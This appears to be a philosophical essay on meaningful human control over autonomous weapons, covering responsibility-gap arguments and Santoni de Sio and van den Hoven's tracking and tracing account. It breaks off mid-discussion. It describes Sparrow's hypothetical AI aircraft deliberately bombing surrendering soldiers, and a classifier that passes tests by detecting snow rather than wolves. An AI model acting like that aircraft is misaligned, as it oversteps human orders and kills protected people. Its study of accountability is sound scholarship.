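# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons: the philosophical accounts and the problem of trust

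## Autonomous weapons and the demand for meaningful human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Meaningful human control is the kind of control over force that keeps people morally responsible for its effects. Campaigners, diplomats and philosophers have argued over the phrase since it was introduced in 2013. Most of them want some version of this control, but they disagree about what it requires, for example whether a person has to decide on each attack or whether careful planning beforehand is enough.

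Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what happens between activation and attack, not on how sophisticated the machine is. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to uphold the laws of war, uses a working definition of this kind in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), where a weapon counts as autonomous if it can both select targets (search for, detect, identify or track them) and attack them without human intervention. Armed forces already own a limited number of such weapons, including systems that defend ships and vehicles against incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. As Anews points out in a guide to the subject, a remotely operated drone may leave every decision about targets and force to its operator, in which case it falls outside the definition.

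A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally approves the strike. The distinction between such software and an autonomous weapon is clear in theory but less clear in practice. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) described research on displays in which a computer interprets the radar data and shows the pilot moving icons marked as probable friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but relies on the computer's information to do so. A targeting system, in the broad sense, is an autonomous weapon or a decision-support system together with the people, data and procedures around it.

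Military writers often sort these arrangements by where the human stands in relation to a "loop" of decisions. With a person in the loop, the weapon waits for approval before each attack. With a person on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a supervisor watches and can stop it. With everyone out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or can stop it. These terms are handy, but they only describe whether a person is present, and a person's presence can contribute very little. Someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, and has no other information, is still in the loop. That example comes from Article 36 (2014), a British campaign group that works on weapons law.

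Three duties in international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, run through the whole debate, and Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, treats them as requirements on every attack:

- Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
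- Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precautions require the people who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

### Three ethical objections

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sorts the ethical case against autonomous weapons into three objections. One is that robots of the near future will not be able to make the distinctions the law requires, so giving them military tasks will lead to more wrongful deaths. This is a prediction about technology, and it could turn out false. In a 2011 doctrine note, the British Ministry of Defence called distinction and proportionality particularly problematic for a machine, but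 it also thought that good enough artificial intelligence would probably arrive in less than 15 years. According to the ICRC, the main ethical argument for autonomous weapons is that precise and reliable machines might respect the law better and do less harm to civilians.

Article 36 tried to base the objection on something other than how well machines perform. It argued that nobody can "solve" proportionality as a software problem, because no formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, so someone has to make a moral judgement. The group also argued that the law draws its force from people who are free to break it but choose to comply, and that no one would want a weapon with that freedom. If this is right, even a machine with a perfect record would not be following the law. But an objection that does not depend on performance may carry little weight with anyone who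 cares mostly about how many civilians die.

What is left is close to the second objection, that letting a machine control the life and death of a human being is wrong in itself, however advanced the machine. The Holy See has taken this position, as did Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer, at a 2014 expert meeting in Geneva. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, he called machine targeting without human deliberation inherently inhumane and an affront to dignity. Test results can neither refute nor support this objection, so the case for it has to rest on moral argument alone.

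The third objection is that if an autonomous weapon kills people it should not have killed, it may be hard or impossible to hold any soldier or official responsible. This objection has influenced the idea of meaningful human control more than the other two.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly bear responsibility, though it seems someone should. The term comes from Matthias (2004), *The responsibility gap*, which discusses lifts, Mars vehicles and toy robots more than weapons.

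Matthias argues that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what it will do, so the operator can predict the results and is responsible for them. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible instead. Matthias contrasts this with a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. He imagines a lift system in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings in use. Engineers can't inspect a neural network to see what it has learned, and they can't remove every error through testing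 beforehand, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible.

Matthias accepts some blameless accidents. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, no one is at fault and society absorbs the loss. But he worries about a growing class of machines for which this becomes normal. He also allows that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling such lifts without a warning. This matters for weapons because a commander who deploys a machine knowing that it may go wrong seems much like a seller who knows the same.

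Sparrow turned the problem into an argument against using the weapons at all. His first premise is that a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially civilian deaths. He writes that killing people when no one will answer for it treats them like vermin, and that war crimes cannot be prosecuted if there is no one to hold responsible. He then imagines an aircraft directed by an advanced artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system bombs them deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a malfunction. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom the court should try when there is no human pilot.

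The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the military that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the military took on the risk. And a system that learns from experience will make choices that the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

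The commanding officer is the obvious candidate for responsibility, and the one armed forces prefer. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that shells may land off target, and answers for it when they do. Sparrow thinks the same applies to autonomous weapons if "autonomy" only means that the weapon is somewhat unpredictable. But he thinks the comparison fails once the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it. At some point the officer would be blamed for decisions they did not make.

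Sparrow argues that to hold the machine itself responsible, people would have to be able to punish it, and punishment requires a being that can suffer in a way others find morally compelling. He doesn't foresee such a machine. If one were built, it would have the moral standing of a person, so sending it to die in place of a soldier would gain nothing. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but not mature enough to bear the blame themselves. He concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

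Sparrow's argument depends most on the step about the commander, which is also the least secure. He doesn't say at what point a weapon's choices stop being the officer's responsibility, and he admits that the sense in which the machine "could" do otherwise remains somewhat mysterious. He also grants that existing fire-and-forget weapons raise no new ethical question. Critics have challenged the same step. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, appeals to the chain of command, which already divides responsibility among many people. Both replies identify somebody to answer for the deaths, but it is harder to say whether that is fair to the person held responsible.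 A volunteer has at least consented, though they still lack control over what the machines do.

The simplest solution would be to require a person to approve every use of lethal force. Sparrow agrees that this avoids the problem for a while but doubts that it will last. Combat is getting faster than human reactions, an enemy can jam the radio link needed for approval, and a country that requires approval will be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. He adds that the pilot with the computer-drawn icons has a version of the same problem even though a human makes the final decision.

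### Where the phrase came from, and why it spread

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". His ministry's 2011 doctrine note had described an unmanned aircraft that looks for a certain type of target and reports to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. But the note also said that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and that this would be lawful provided the system assessed the legal principles properly.

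Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that a promise of "human control" by itself rules out almost nothing, because nobody imagines a weapon for which no human sets any parameters. It asked the UK government to commit instead to meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three requirements. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system has proposed a given object as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. Second, a human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

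A group of experts warned of the loss of human control over weapons in a statement in Berlin in 2010, and a 2012 Pentagon directive also used the words "human control". Article 36 later added "meaningful". Heather Roff, who worked on the idea with Article 36's head, Richard Moyes, from 2014, recalls in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that Moyes privately called it a "political concept", a way to get states to the negotiating table. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, based the concept on two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that pressing a button on a computer's cue, without understanding, is not control in any substantive sense. These premises rule out the two extremes but don't settle which forms of control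 between them count as meaningful.

That was an advantage for diplomacy. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that governments and the public could understand the phrase without technical knowledge, that it named a goal opposing sides might share, and that it did not require them to predict the technology. The phrase also fitted a body of law that already assigns decisions to people. At the Geneva meeting of May 2014, many states welcomed it as a basis for discussion, though some wanted more work on it first.

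### The trouble with "meaningful"

Article 36 had asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, but UNIDIR found that people soon used the phrase without mentioning attacks, so that it could equally refer to control over a weapon system or over certain of its functions. People also disagreed about what counted as control. Some required an operator who monitors the system and makes every critical decision, while others thought a reliable design was enough. Crootof reports that some proposed readings would let humans be off the loop altogether. By 2026 "control" could mean anything from a person pulling the trigger to an engineer writing targeting code years before the battle, and Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, judged the word too vague to be of practical use.

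The vagueness also affected how the weapons were defined. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) described fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. That definition rules out an autonomous weapon under meaningful human control, while the ICRC's allows for one. Two delegates could therefore agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree about whether a ban would cover it.

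Article 36 (2016) replied that its critics were fixating on an adjective. It argued that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states worked out what control consists of, and that "meaningful" was meant to signal that this work remained. UNIDIR had made a similar point: the laws of war prohibit "unnecessary suffering" without defining it. This is a fair defence of the word as a starting point, but it is weaker more than a decade later, with states still divided after the Geneva talks of November 2026. It also offers little help to engineers and lawmakers, who, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven complained, could not tell which design guidelines or regulations should follow from the term. Their own account ties control to how a system responds to human reasons.

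Roff objects instead that people have misread the phrase as a demand for physical control, with a person pressing a button for every shot, when it always meant rules and processes that humans set up and govern. The original text partly supports her. It requires a human to start each attack, but it accepts that one attack may include several target objects. The effect of this requirement therefore depends heavily on where an attack ends. Article 36 warned that greater autonomy could stretch the notion of "an attack" until one human judgement covered a whole operation. It also argued that in environments of equal complexity a larger search area and a longer search time always mean less control, but it did not specify a limit for either.

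### The radar-hunting drone

A hypothetical weapon, the radar-hunting drone, makes it easier to compare the positions. It searches an area of 10 km by 10 km for two hours and attacks any vehicle that emits a given radar signal. A commander chooses the signal and the area and orders the launch, after which nobody can recall the drone.

The commander knows what the drone will search for, where it will search and when it will stop, but not which vehicle it will strike, when it will strike or who will be nearby. The drone is an autonomous weapon system by the definition above, and after launch no one is in or on the loop. It resembles real designs. Sparrow described an American munition, then in development, that was to search 33 square miles (about 85 square kilometres) for targets such as missile launchers and armoured vehicles. UNIDIR listed the Harpy, a loitering munition already in service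 in 2014, among the mobile weapons that operate without human approval of the specific target.

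## Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account: control as response to human reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, think people control a weapon when two conditions are met. The weapon, together with the people and procedures around it, must respond to human reasons, and at least one person must understand the weapon and accept responsibility for what it does. They call these conditions tracking and tracing, but they don't mean either term in its military sense of following a target. They reject being in the loop as the test of control. By that test, nobody controls the radar-hunting drone after its launch, because the commander has nothing left to do. They wrote their conditions as design requirements because they think ethical demands have the most effect while engineers are still designing a technology.

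### Why presence and influence are not enough

A person can be in the loop and influence part of a system without controlling the parts that matter more morally. For example, an operator might choose when to fire but be unable to see or change how the software picked the target.

Causing an attack on purpose isn't enough either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person can do this without the psychological capacity to respond well in the circumstances, or without knowing what the system can do. Suppose an officer approves a series of strikes because she wrongly believes that the software screens out ambulances, and one of the strikes hits an ambulance. She helped to cause that strike, but she didn't know she was putting ambulances at risk.

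The law makes a similar distinction. Some kinds of liability, such as strict liability for damages, require only a fairly simple causal link between a person and a harm. Criminal responsibility usually requires more, including knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government could declare its commanders responsible for everything their weapons do, but if the commanders lacked this fuller kind of control, the declaration would be unfair and courts might find it hard to enforce. A theory of control therefore has to explain what this fuller control is, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven look for an explanation in the philosophy of free will.

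### Why the account starts from compatibilism

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, such as genes, upbringing and circumstances. Incompatibilists think they can't. Some incompatibilists, called libertarians, think people are responsible because they have a special power to escape these causes. Others, called free will sceptics, think no one has this power and so no one is ever responsible. Compatibilists think people can be responsible for some of their actions without any special power.

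Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on compatibilism without claiming to settle the debate about free will and moral responsibility. If responsible decisions need a power that only humans have, then handing any decision to a machine might seem to remove responsibility for it, whatever the machine is like. They note that this thought often underlies the view that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves. If sceptics are right that nobody is ever morally responsible, then nobody is responsible for an attack by a human pilot either, and autonomous weapons can't create a responsibility gap. Compatibilism at least allows that some ways of delegating decisions preserve responsibility and others don't.

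But not every version of compatibilism is adequate. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume thought that an action was free if it came from the person's own desires and character rather than outside force. Many actions of people with serious mental disorders meet that standard, yet it seems wrong to hold those people responsible. More recent compatibilists therefore require a capacity for rational control.

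The argument against libertarianism is less decisive than it looks, because a libertarian could say that the commander freely chose to launch the drone and is responsible for whatever she could foresee when she did. This objection matters little to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, since the theory of control they go on to use doesn't require compatibilism to be true. John Martin Fischer, one of the theory's originators, thinks it can hold whether or not every event has a determining cause.

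### Guidance control

Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out the theory in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They hold that people are responsible for an action only if they have guidance control over it, which is different from the power to do something else. Fischer (2010) explains the difference in *Precis of My Way* with an example involving two cars.

In the first case a driver turns her car right and could have turned it left. She guides the car, and Fischer calls her power to guide it elsewhere regulative control. In the second case the steering has a fault that the driver doesn't know about. If she tried to turn in any other direction, the car would go right anyway. She wants to go right, so the fault has no effect and she steers as she did in the first case. She lacks regulative control because the car could not have gone left, but she still guides it, so she has guidance control.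 A driver whose car swerves right because she sneezed does not have guidance control. Fischer concludes that responsibility requires guidance control but not regulative control.

This helps with weapons that nobody can recall. After launch, the commander of the radar-hunting drone cannot make it do anything else. If responsibility required that power at every moment, she would stop being responsible at launch, but on Fischer's view she might remain responsible. The comparison with the driver is imperfect, because the driver guides her car throughout the turn, while the commander no longer guides the drone. It therefore matters whether the drone's behavior still reflects her reasons.

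A person has guidance control over an action when the action comes from a mechanism that is moderately responsive to reasons and is the person's own. By "mechanism" Fischer means the way the action comes about, such as ordinary deliberation. To check whether a mechanism is responsive, one keeps it fixed, imagines that the person has good reasons to act differently, and asks whether they would do so in a suitable range of cases. The person doesn't have to be able to bring these cases about, because the cases only show what the actual mechanism is disposed to do.

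Fischer also separates recognising reasons from reacting to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobic who recognises that a person in the street needs help, and that helping would be safe, but whose phobia stops him from leaving the house. Powerful drugs and some brain injuries can also make people unresponsive to reasons in a way that excuses them.

The second condition, ownership, is needed because a person under hypnosis or secret brain stimulation could still respond very well to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza say that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for this, and they must base these beliefs on evidence in an appropriate way. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly chosen a random mechanism, so they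 can't blame the coin for the result.

### Tracking the facts

Fischer and Ravizza wrote mainly about what goes on in one person's mind or brain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory by treating an autonomous weapon as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act. They appeal to philosophers who think the mind extends into tools and surroundings, although a reader who rejects that theory can still accept that people act through weapons. The extended mechanism is easier to break. In an ordinary decision, one person notices the facts, weighs the reasons and acts. With an autonomous weapon, a sensor may pick up the facts, a commander may have the reasons and software may start the attack, and any of the connections between them can fail.

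Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to define "responsive" more precisely. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, but some justified true beliefs aren't knowledge. Suppose a man is watching Roger Federer play Rafael Nadal in a Wimbledon final. He goes to the kitchen for coffee, comes back to see Federer serving for the match, and switches off the television, convinced that Federer has won. But rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final between the same players. Play later resumed and Federer did win. The man's belief is true and he had good grounds for it, but he doesn't know that Federer won.

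Nozick's definition explains why. A person S knows a proposition P only if:

1. P is true.
2. S believes that P.
3. If P were not true, S would not believe that P.
4. If P were true, S would believe that P.

The man fails condition 3, because he would have believed that Federer had won even if Nadal had won. Condition 4 goes beyond the first two because it also covers slightly different situations in which P is still true.

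Conditions 3 and 4 are subjunctive conditionals, which describe what would happen if things were different. The "if–then" of elementary logic is much weaker, because it counts as true whenever the "if" part is false. Read that way, "if children are present, the sensor reports them" is true of a dead sensor at every site without children. Read as a subjunctive, it is false, because the sensor would not report children if they were there.

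Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a system that a soldier uses to find out whether there are children at a target. The system tracks the presence of children if two things hold:

- If children were present, the system would register them.
- If no children were present, the system would not register any.

A system that never reports children meets the second requirement but fails the first, while one that reports children everywhere does the reverse, and soldiers would soon learn to ignore it. Real sensors make both kinds of mistake, and modern recognition software works with probabilities, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't exclude it for that reason. They say that people may need to set a reasonable threshold for how reliable a system must be for a given purpose, but they don't suggest a figure. Two people who accepted their account could therefore disagree about whether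 a detector that missed one group of children in twenty tracked the presence of children well enough for a weapon.

Whether a system tracks something also depends on who is using it. In a footnote, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a fuel gauge that always shows 10 per cent more fuel than the tank holds. The old crew know about the error and correct for it, so for them the gauge tracks the fuel. A new crew who haven't heard about it will believe they have more fuel than they do. Training and changes of staff can therefore affect whether tracking holds.

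### Tracking human reasons

The second half of the tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to change with the relevant human moral reasons. This rules out a weapon that detects children perfectly but fires at the target anyway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to those reasons, however many layers of software and machinery lie between a person and the final effect. A weapon that happened to respond well would therefore not qualify if no one could show that it did.

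To illustrate the second half, they suppose that the people at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, not children. The men could in principle be a legitimate target, so the humans' reasons would be different and the system should change its behaviour to match. The example doesn't separate the two halves very well, since the reasons change only because the facts at the target have changed. A ceasefire is a clearer case. A sensor would register the same vehicles an hour after the ceasefire as an hour before, but the reason for attacking them has gone, and a weapon that carries on attacking has failed to track the humans' reasons.

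When a system does its job efficiently but doesn't respond in both ways, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare it to a person acting under the influence of a drug or a phobia. A human mind causes the action, but without the rational control that responsibility requires. The standard is demanding, although they add that it doesn't require the machine to have any general capacity for moral understanding. A weapon could meet it with simple rules, provided that the rules made it act as the relevant people's reasons would require in the situations it encountered.

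The reasons have to be human, but the definition doesn't specify whose they are. A system may count as under control even if it sometimes goes against its operator, as long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of others in the chain, such as designers, lawmakers or policymakers. For example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a self-driving car to follow the traffic rules and sometimes the unwritten customs of the road, but perhaps not one driver's private interpretation of them. For weapons, they say that people have to work out whose reasons count case by case, based on the system, the chain of command and the circumstances. Later versions of the account try to narrow down whose reasons count.

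It also means that moral disagreements can reappear as disagreements about control. Two officers might agree on the definition of tracking and on everything a weapon does, but still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control because only one of them thinks it should refuse to fire near a mosque. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence, and say that deciding which reasons are relevant means deciding which norms and values a system should follow.

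### The wolves and the snow

A system can produce the right answers and still fail to track what matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a classifier, a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. In their telling, it sorts new pictures without mistakes, but it does so only by checking for snow, because most of the wolves it had learned from were standing in snow and the huskies were not.

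Suppose, for example, that the test set has 50 photographs of wolves, all on snow, and 50 of huskies, all on grass. A program that answers "wolf" whenever it detects snow and "husky" otherwise gets all 100 right, and nobody could tell from the score that it was detecting only snow. If someone edits the photographs to put the same wolves on grass and the same huskies on snow, the program gets all 100 wrong.

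| Invented test set | Wolves | Huskies | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 on snow | 50 on grass | 100 of 100 |
| Mixed | 40 on snow, 10 on grass | 40 on grass, 10 on snow | 80 of 100 |
| Swapped | 50 on grass | 50 on snow | 0 of 100 |

To track wolves, the program would have to answer "wolf" when shown a wolf, and not when shown a husky, in many different settings. A test set in which each animal always appears against its own kind of background can't show whether it would.

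The real classifier was less impressive than it sounds in the retelling. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They used only 20 pictures, chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. The researchers showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without any. Ten of the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world. After the researchers showed them which parts of each picture had led to the answer, only three did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

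The experiment is small, and because the fault was deliberate it can't show how often such faults occur. Another result in the same paper is better evidence that they occur unplanned. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program on a widely used collection of internet posts to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It scored 94 per cent on held-back posts from the same collection. But it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, nearly all of them in the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent, not much better than guessing. The researchers then removed many of the misleading words and trained a second version. It scored only 88.6 per cent on the original test but 69 per cent on the web pages, so anyone choosing between the two by their original test scores would have picked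 the one that was less accurate on the web pages.

The 2018 paper also mentions software that supposedly confused enemy and friendly tanks because of the clouds in its training pictures. The details of this story vary. *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, for instance, retells it with camouflaged tanks and empty forest instead of enemy and friendly tanks. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which investigates the story's origins, concludes that the event probably never happened, so the story is best left aside.

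### Tracing

While tracking concerns how a system responds, tracing concerns whether someone behind it can answer for it. Tracing develops Fischer and Ravizza's idea that people must take ownership of the mechanisms they act from. The standard example in philosophy is the drunk driver. He may be too drunk at the moment of the crash to control the car or respond to reasons, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier choice, made while sober, to drink when he knew he was going to drive. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

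The drunk driver example involves one person at two moments, but a weapon involves many people and some machinery, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use aviation to extend the idea. Airliners carry collision avoidance systems that steer them out of each other's way in an emergency. Pilots can override the system, but they normally defer to it when there are only seconds to act. If the system prevents a pilot from doing what he ought to do in those seconds, he may have no way to avoid a crash. He may still be responsible if he could have checked the system beforehand and didn't. But he can't check everything himself and has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them failed, the responsibility may trace back to that person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers have a duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

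Tracing holds if at least one person involved in designing or using the system meets two requirements:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The same person must both understand the weapon and accept moral responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume that the commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Nobody intends any misuse. The organisation as a whole has the necessary knowledge and the willingness to answer for the results, but no individual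 has both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap and that the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

Tracing requires at least one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. Among the programmers and commanders, someone understands the system and someone accepts responsibility for it, but they may be different people.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist on one person, even though organisations divide up work all the time, because they see tracing as a way to prevent harm as well as to find someone to blame afterwards. It is supposed to ensure that someone who can see harm coming also has a motive to prevent it. A programmer who knows that the radar-hunting drone can't detect bystanders, but thinks that bystanders are the commander's business, has no motive to stop a launch near a village. The commander has the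 motive but doesn't know about the drone's limit. If the programmer explains it and the commander understands, the commander meets both requirements.

This verdict is in some tension with the wording of the definition, which requires a person only to be "in a position to understand" that others may blame them. The programmers seem to be in that position, since a moment's thought would tell them. If so, they meet both requirements and there is no gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven must have a stricter reading in mind, on which the person actually recognises the responsibility as theirs. They say something similar about commanders, who may leave a weapon outside human control if they don't feel that its actions are their own, however strict their legal duties are. The stricter reading fits the aim of preventing harm better, but it has the awkward consequence that people could create a responsibility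 gap simply by not thinking about their responsibilities, and they might be to blame for that.

Tracing also limits what a learning machine may do. Matthias's lift adapted to its building until nobody was in a position to predict or understand what it might do, so nobody met the first requirement. The volunteer who accepts "blank check" responsibility in advance also fails to meet it, because he doesn't understand the machines. On this account, the responsibility gap remains open in such cases and is evidence that people have lost control.

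### What the account implies about weapons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed in 2018 with critics of autonomous weapons that the robots of the time could not follow the reasoning about necessity, distinction and proportionality that the law requires, or adjust to the many morally relevant details of a battlefield. A robot would have to tell civilians from combatants, and also tell ordinary civilians from those who appeared to be taking part in armed resistance. A robot without these abilities would not be under meaningful human control if it could start an attack in an unstructured environment without human supervision.

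Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are doubtful about tracing too. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, who listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone. The general has to compare its range, accuracy and explosive power with those of human-operated weapons, and judge whether it can comply with the law in that place. The general also has to consider whether the mission needs closer supervision, whether anyone could switch the drone off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators have been trained. A procedure can require commanders to consider all this, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will always be able to do it properly.

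Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the demand, which Peter Asaro and others make, that a person decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They agree with the scholar Roorda that careful planning can preserve control at a distance, but not that existing procedures will be enough for every future weapon. They think highly autonomous weapons could remain under meaningful human control if both the technology and the institutions improved and armed forces used the weapons only for suitable operations. In a footnote, they add that some defence systems may already be both fully autonomous and under control. This seems most plausible for systems with a narrow task and predictable surroundings.

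They don't discuss the radar-hunting drone, so what follows applies their conditions to it. The drone reliably tracks whether a vehicle is emitting the signal, and attacks only if it is. No other fact changes its behaviour, so it would attack even if a school bus were standing next to the vehicle or the crew had surrendered with the radar still on. The signal works like the snow in the photographs. It often accompanies a legitimate target, but it isn't what makes the target legitimate. The drone therefore fails the tracking condition when it is used in a populated area by a commander who wants to spare civilians.

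The same drone might pass in another place. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that designers can improve control by changing the surroundings as well as the machine. If a self-driving car can't deal safely with cyclists, a city can give it a separate lane. Similarly, a commander could choose 100 square kilometres of desert where she has good evidence that there will be no civilians for the next two hours. The signal would then be a much better guide to what she has reason to attack. Tracing would also require her to know that the drone can't detect bystanders or a surrender, and to accept that she must answer for the result if her evidence is wrong.

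Changes after the launch are harder to deal with. If the two sides agree a ceasefire half an hour into the search, the commander's reasons change but the drone doesn't respond. The 2018 paper doesn't specify when a system has to be responsive. If the commander only had to weigh her reasons at launch, even a landmine would meet the condition, because it would track the reasons of the soldier who buried it. The condition makes more sense if the system has to stay responsive for as long as it can attack. A weapon that nobody can recall would then be acceptable only where the relevant reasons are unlikely to change before it stops, so a two-hour limit is far easier to defend than a two-month one.

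### The commander who knows

Suppose a commander knows that her autonomous weapon can't comply with the laws of war, uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage, and gains it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this weapon is under meaningful human control. The tracing condition is met because the commander understands the weapon and is clearly culpable for what it does. They argue that the tracking condition is met too. The weapon ignores many important moral reasons, but it responds to the commander's reasons, wrong as they are, and to the features of the environment that she wants it to respond to.

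Campaigners introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to restrain such weapons, so this result is uncomfortable for the account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be morally acceptable, but not sufficient. The commander has deliberately committed a crime and is clearly responsible for it, so there is no responsibility gap. The attack is wrong for some reason other than a lack of control. People already think this way about simpler weapons. A man who plants a bomb in a market has enough control over it to deserve the blame, but nobody thinks this makes the bomb more acceptable.

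The reply works for blame, but it makes the account less useful for deciding which weapons to allow. Suppose two commanders send identical weapons into the same town. One wants to spare civilians and, because of poor training, believes the weapon can do so. The other knows it can't and doesn't care. The weapons behave identically and kill the same number of people. On this account the first weapon is outside meaningful human control and the second is under it, so a commander could bring a weapon under control by ceasing to care whom it kills. A state that wanted to protect civilians would need a further rule about which reasons are acceptable, such as the legal duty of distinction.

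This verdict is also hard to reconcile with the one on the robots of 2018. Those robots failed the tracking condition partly because they could not follow the reasoning that the law requires. The criminal commander's weapon can't follow it either, yet it passes. Both verdicts can be right only if the relevant reasons are the law's in one case and the commander's in the other, and the paper gives no rule for choosing between them. One solution is to always count the reasons behind the laws of war as relevant. The commander's weapon would then fail the tracking condition, as most people would probably expect, and she would still be responsible because she understood the weapon and chose to use it. But this creates a problem for the theory, because meaningful human control was supposed to be the kind of control that keeps people responsible, and the commander would be fully responsible for a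 weapon that was not under meaningful human control.

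## Whose reasons, which reasons, and how to test for them

Whether the criminal commander's weapon is under meaningful human control depends on which reasons count as relevant, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave no rule for choosing them. Other researchers, several of them also at Delft, have since tried to make the tracking condition more precise. Their work revealed a more basic disagreement, as some of them now doubt that finding a responsible person should be the main aim.

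### Whose reasons count

An operator, a commander, a designer and a legislator may want different things from the same weapon. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) sort people's reasons by how closely those reasons influence what a system does. They developed the idea for cars that can switch between manual and automated driving. Immediate intentions, such as to brake, are closest to the car's behaviour. Plans, such as getting home, are further away, and a society's norms and values are further still. Drivers and other users typically hold the closer reasons, while governments express more distant ones through laws.

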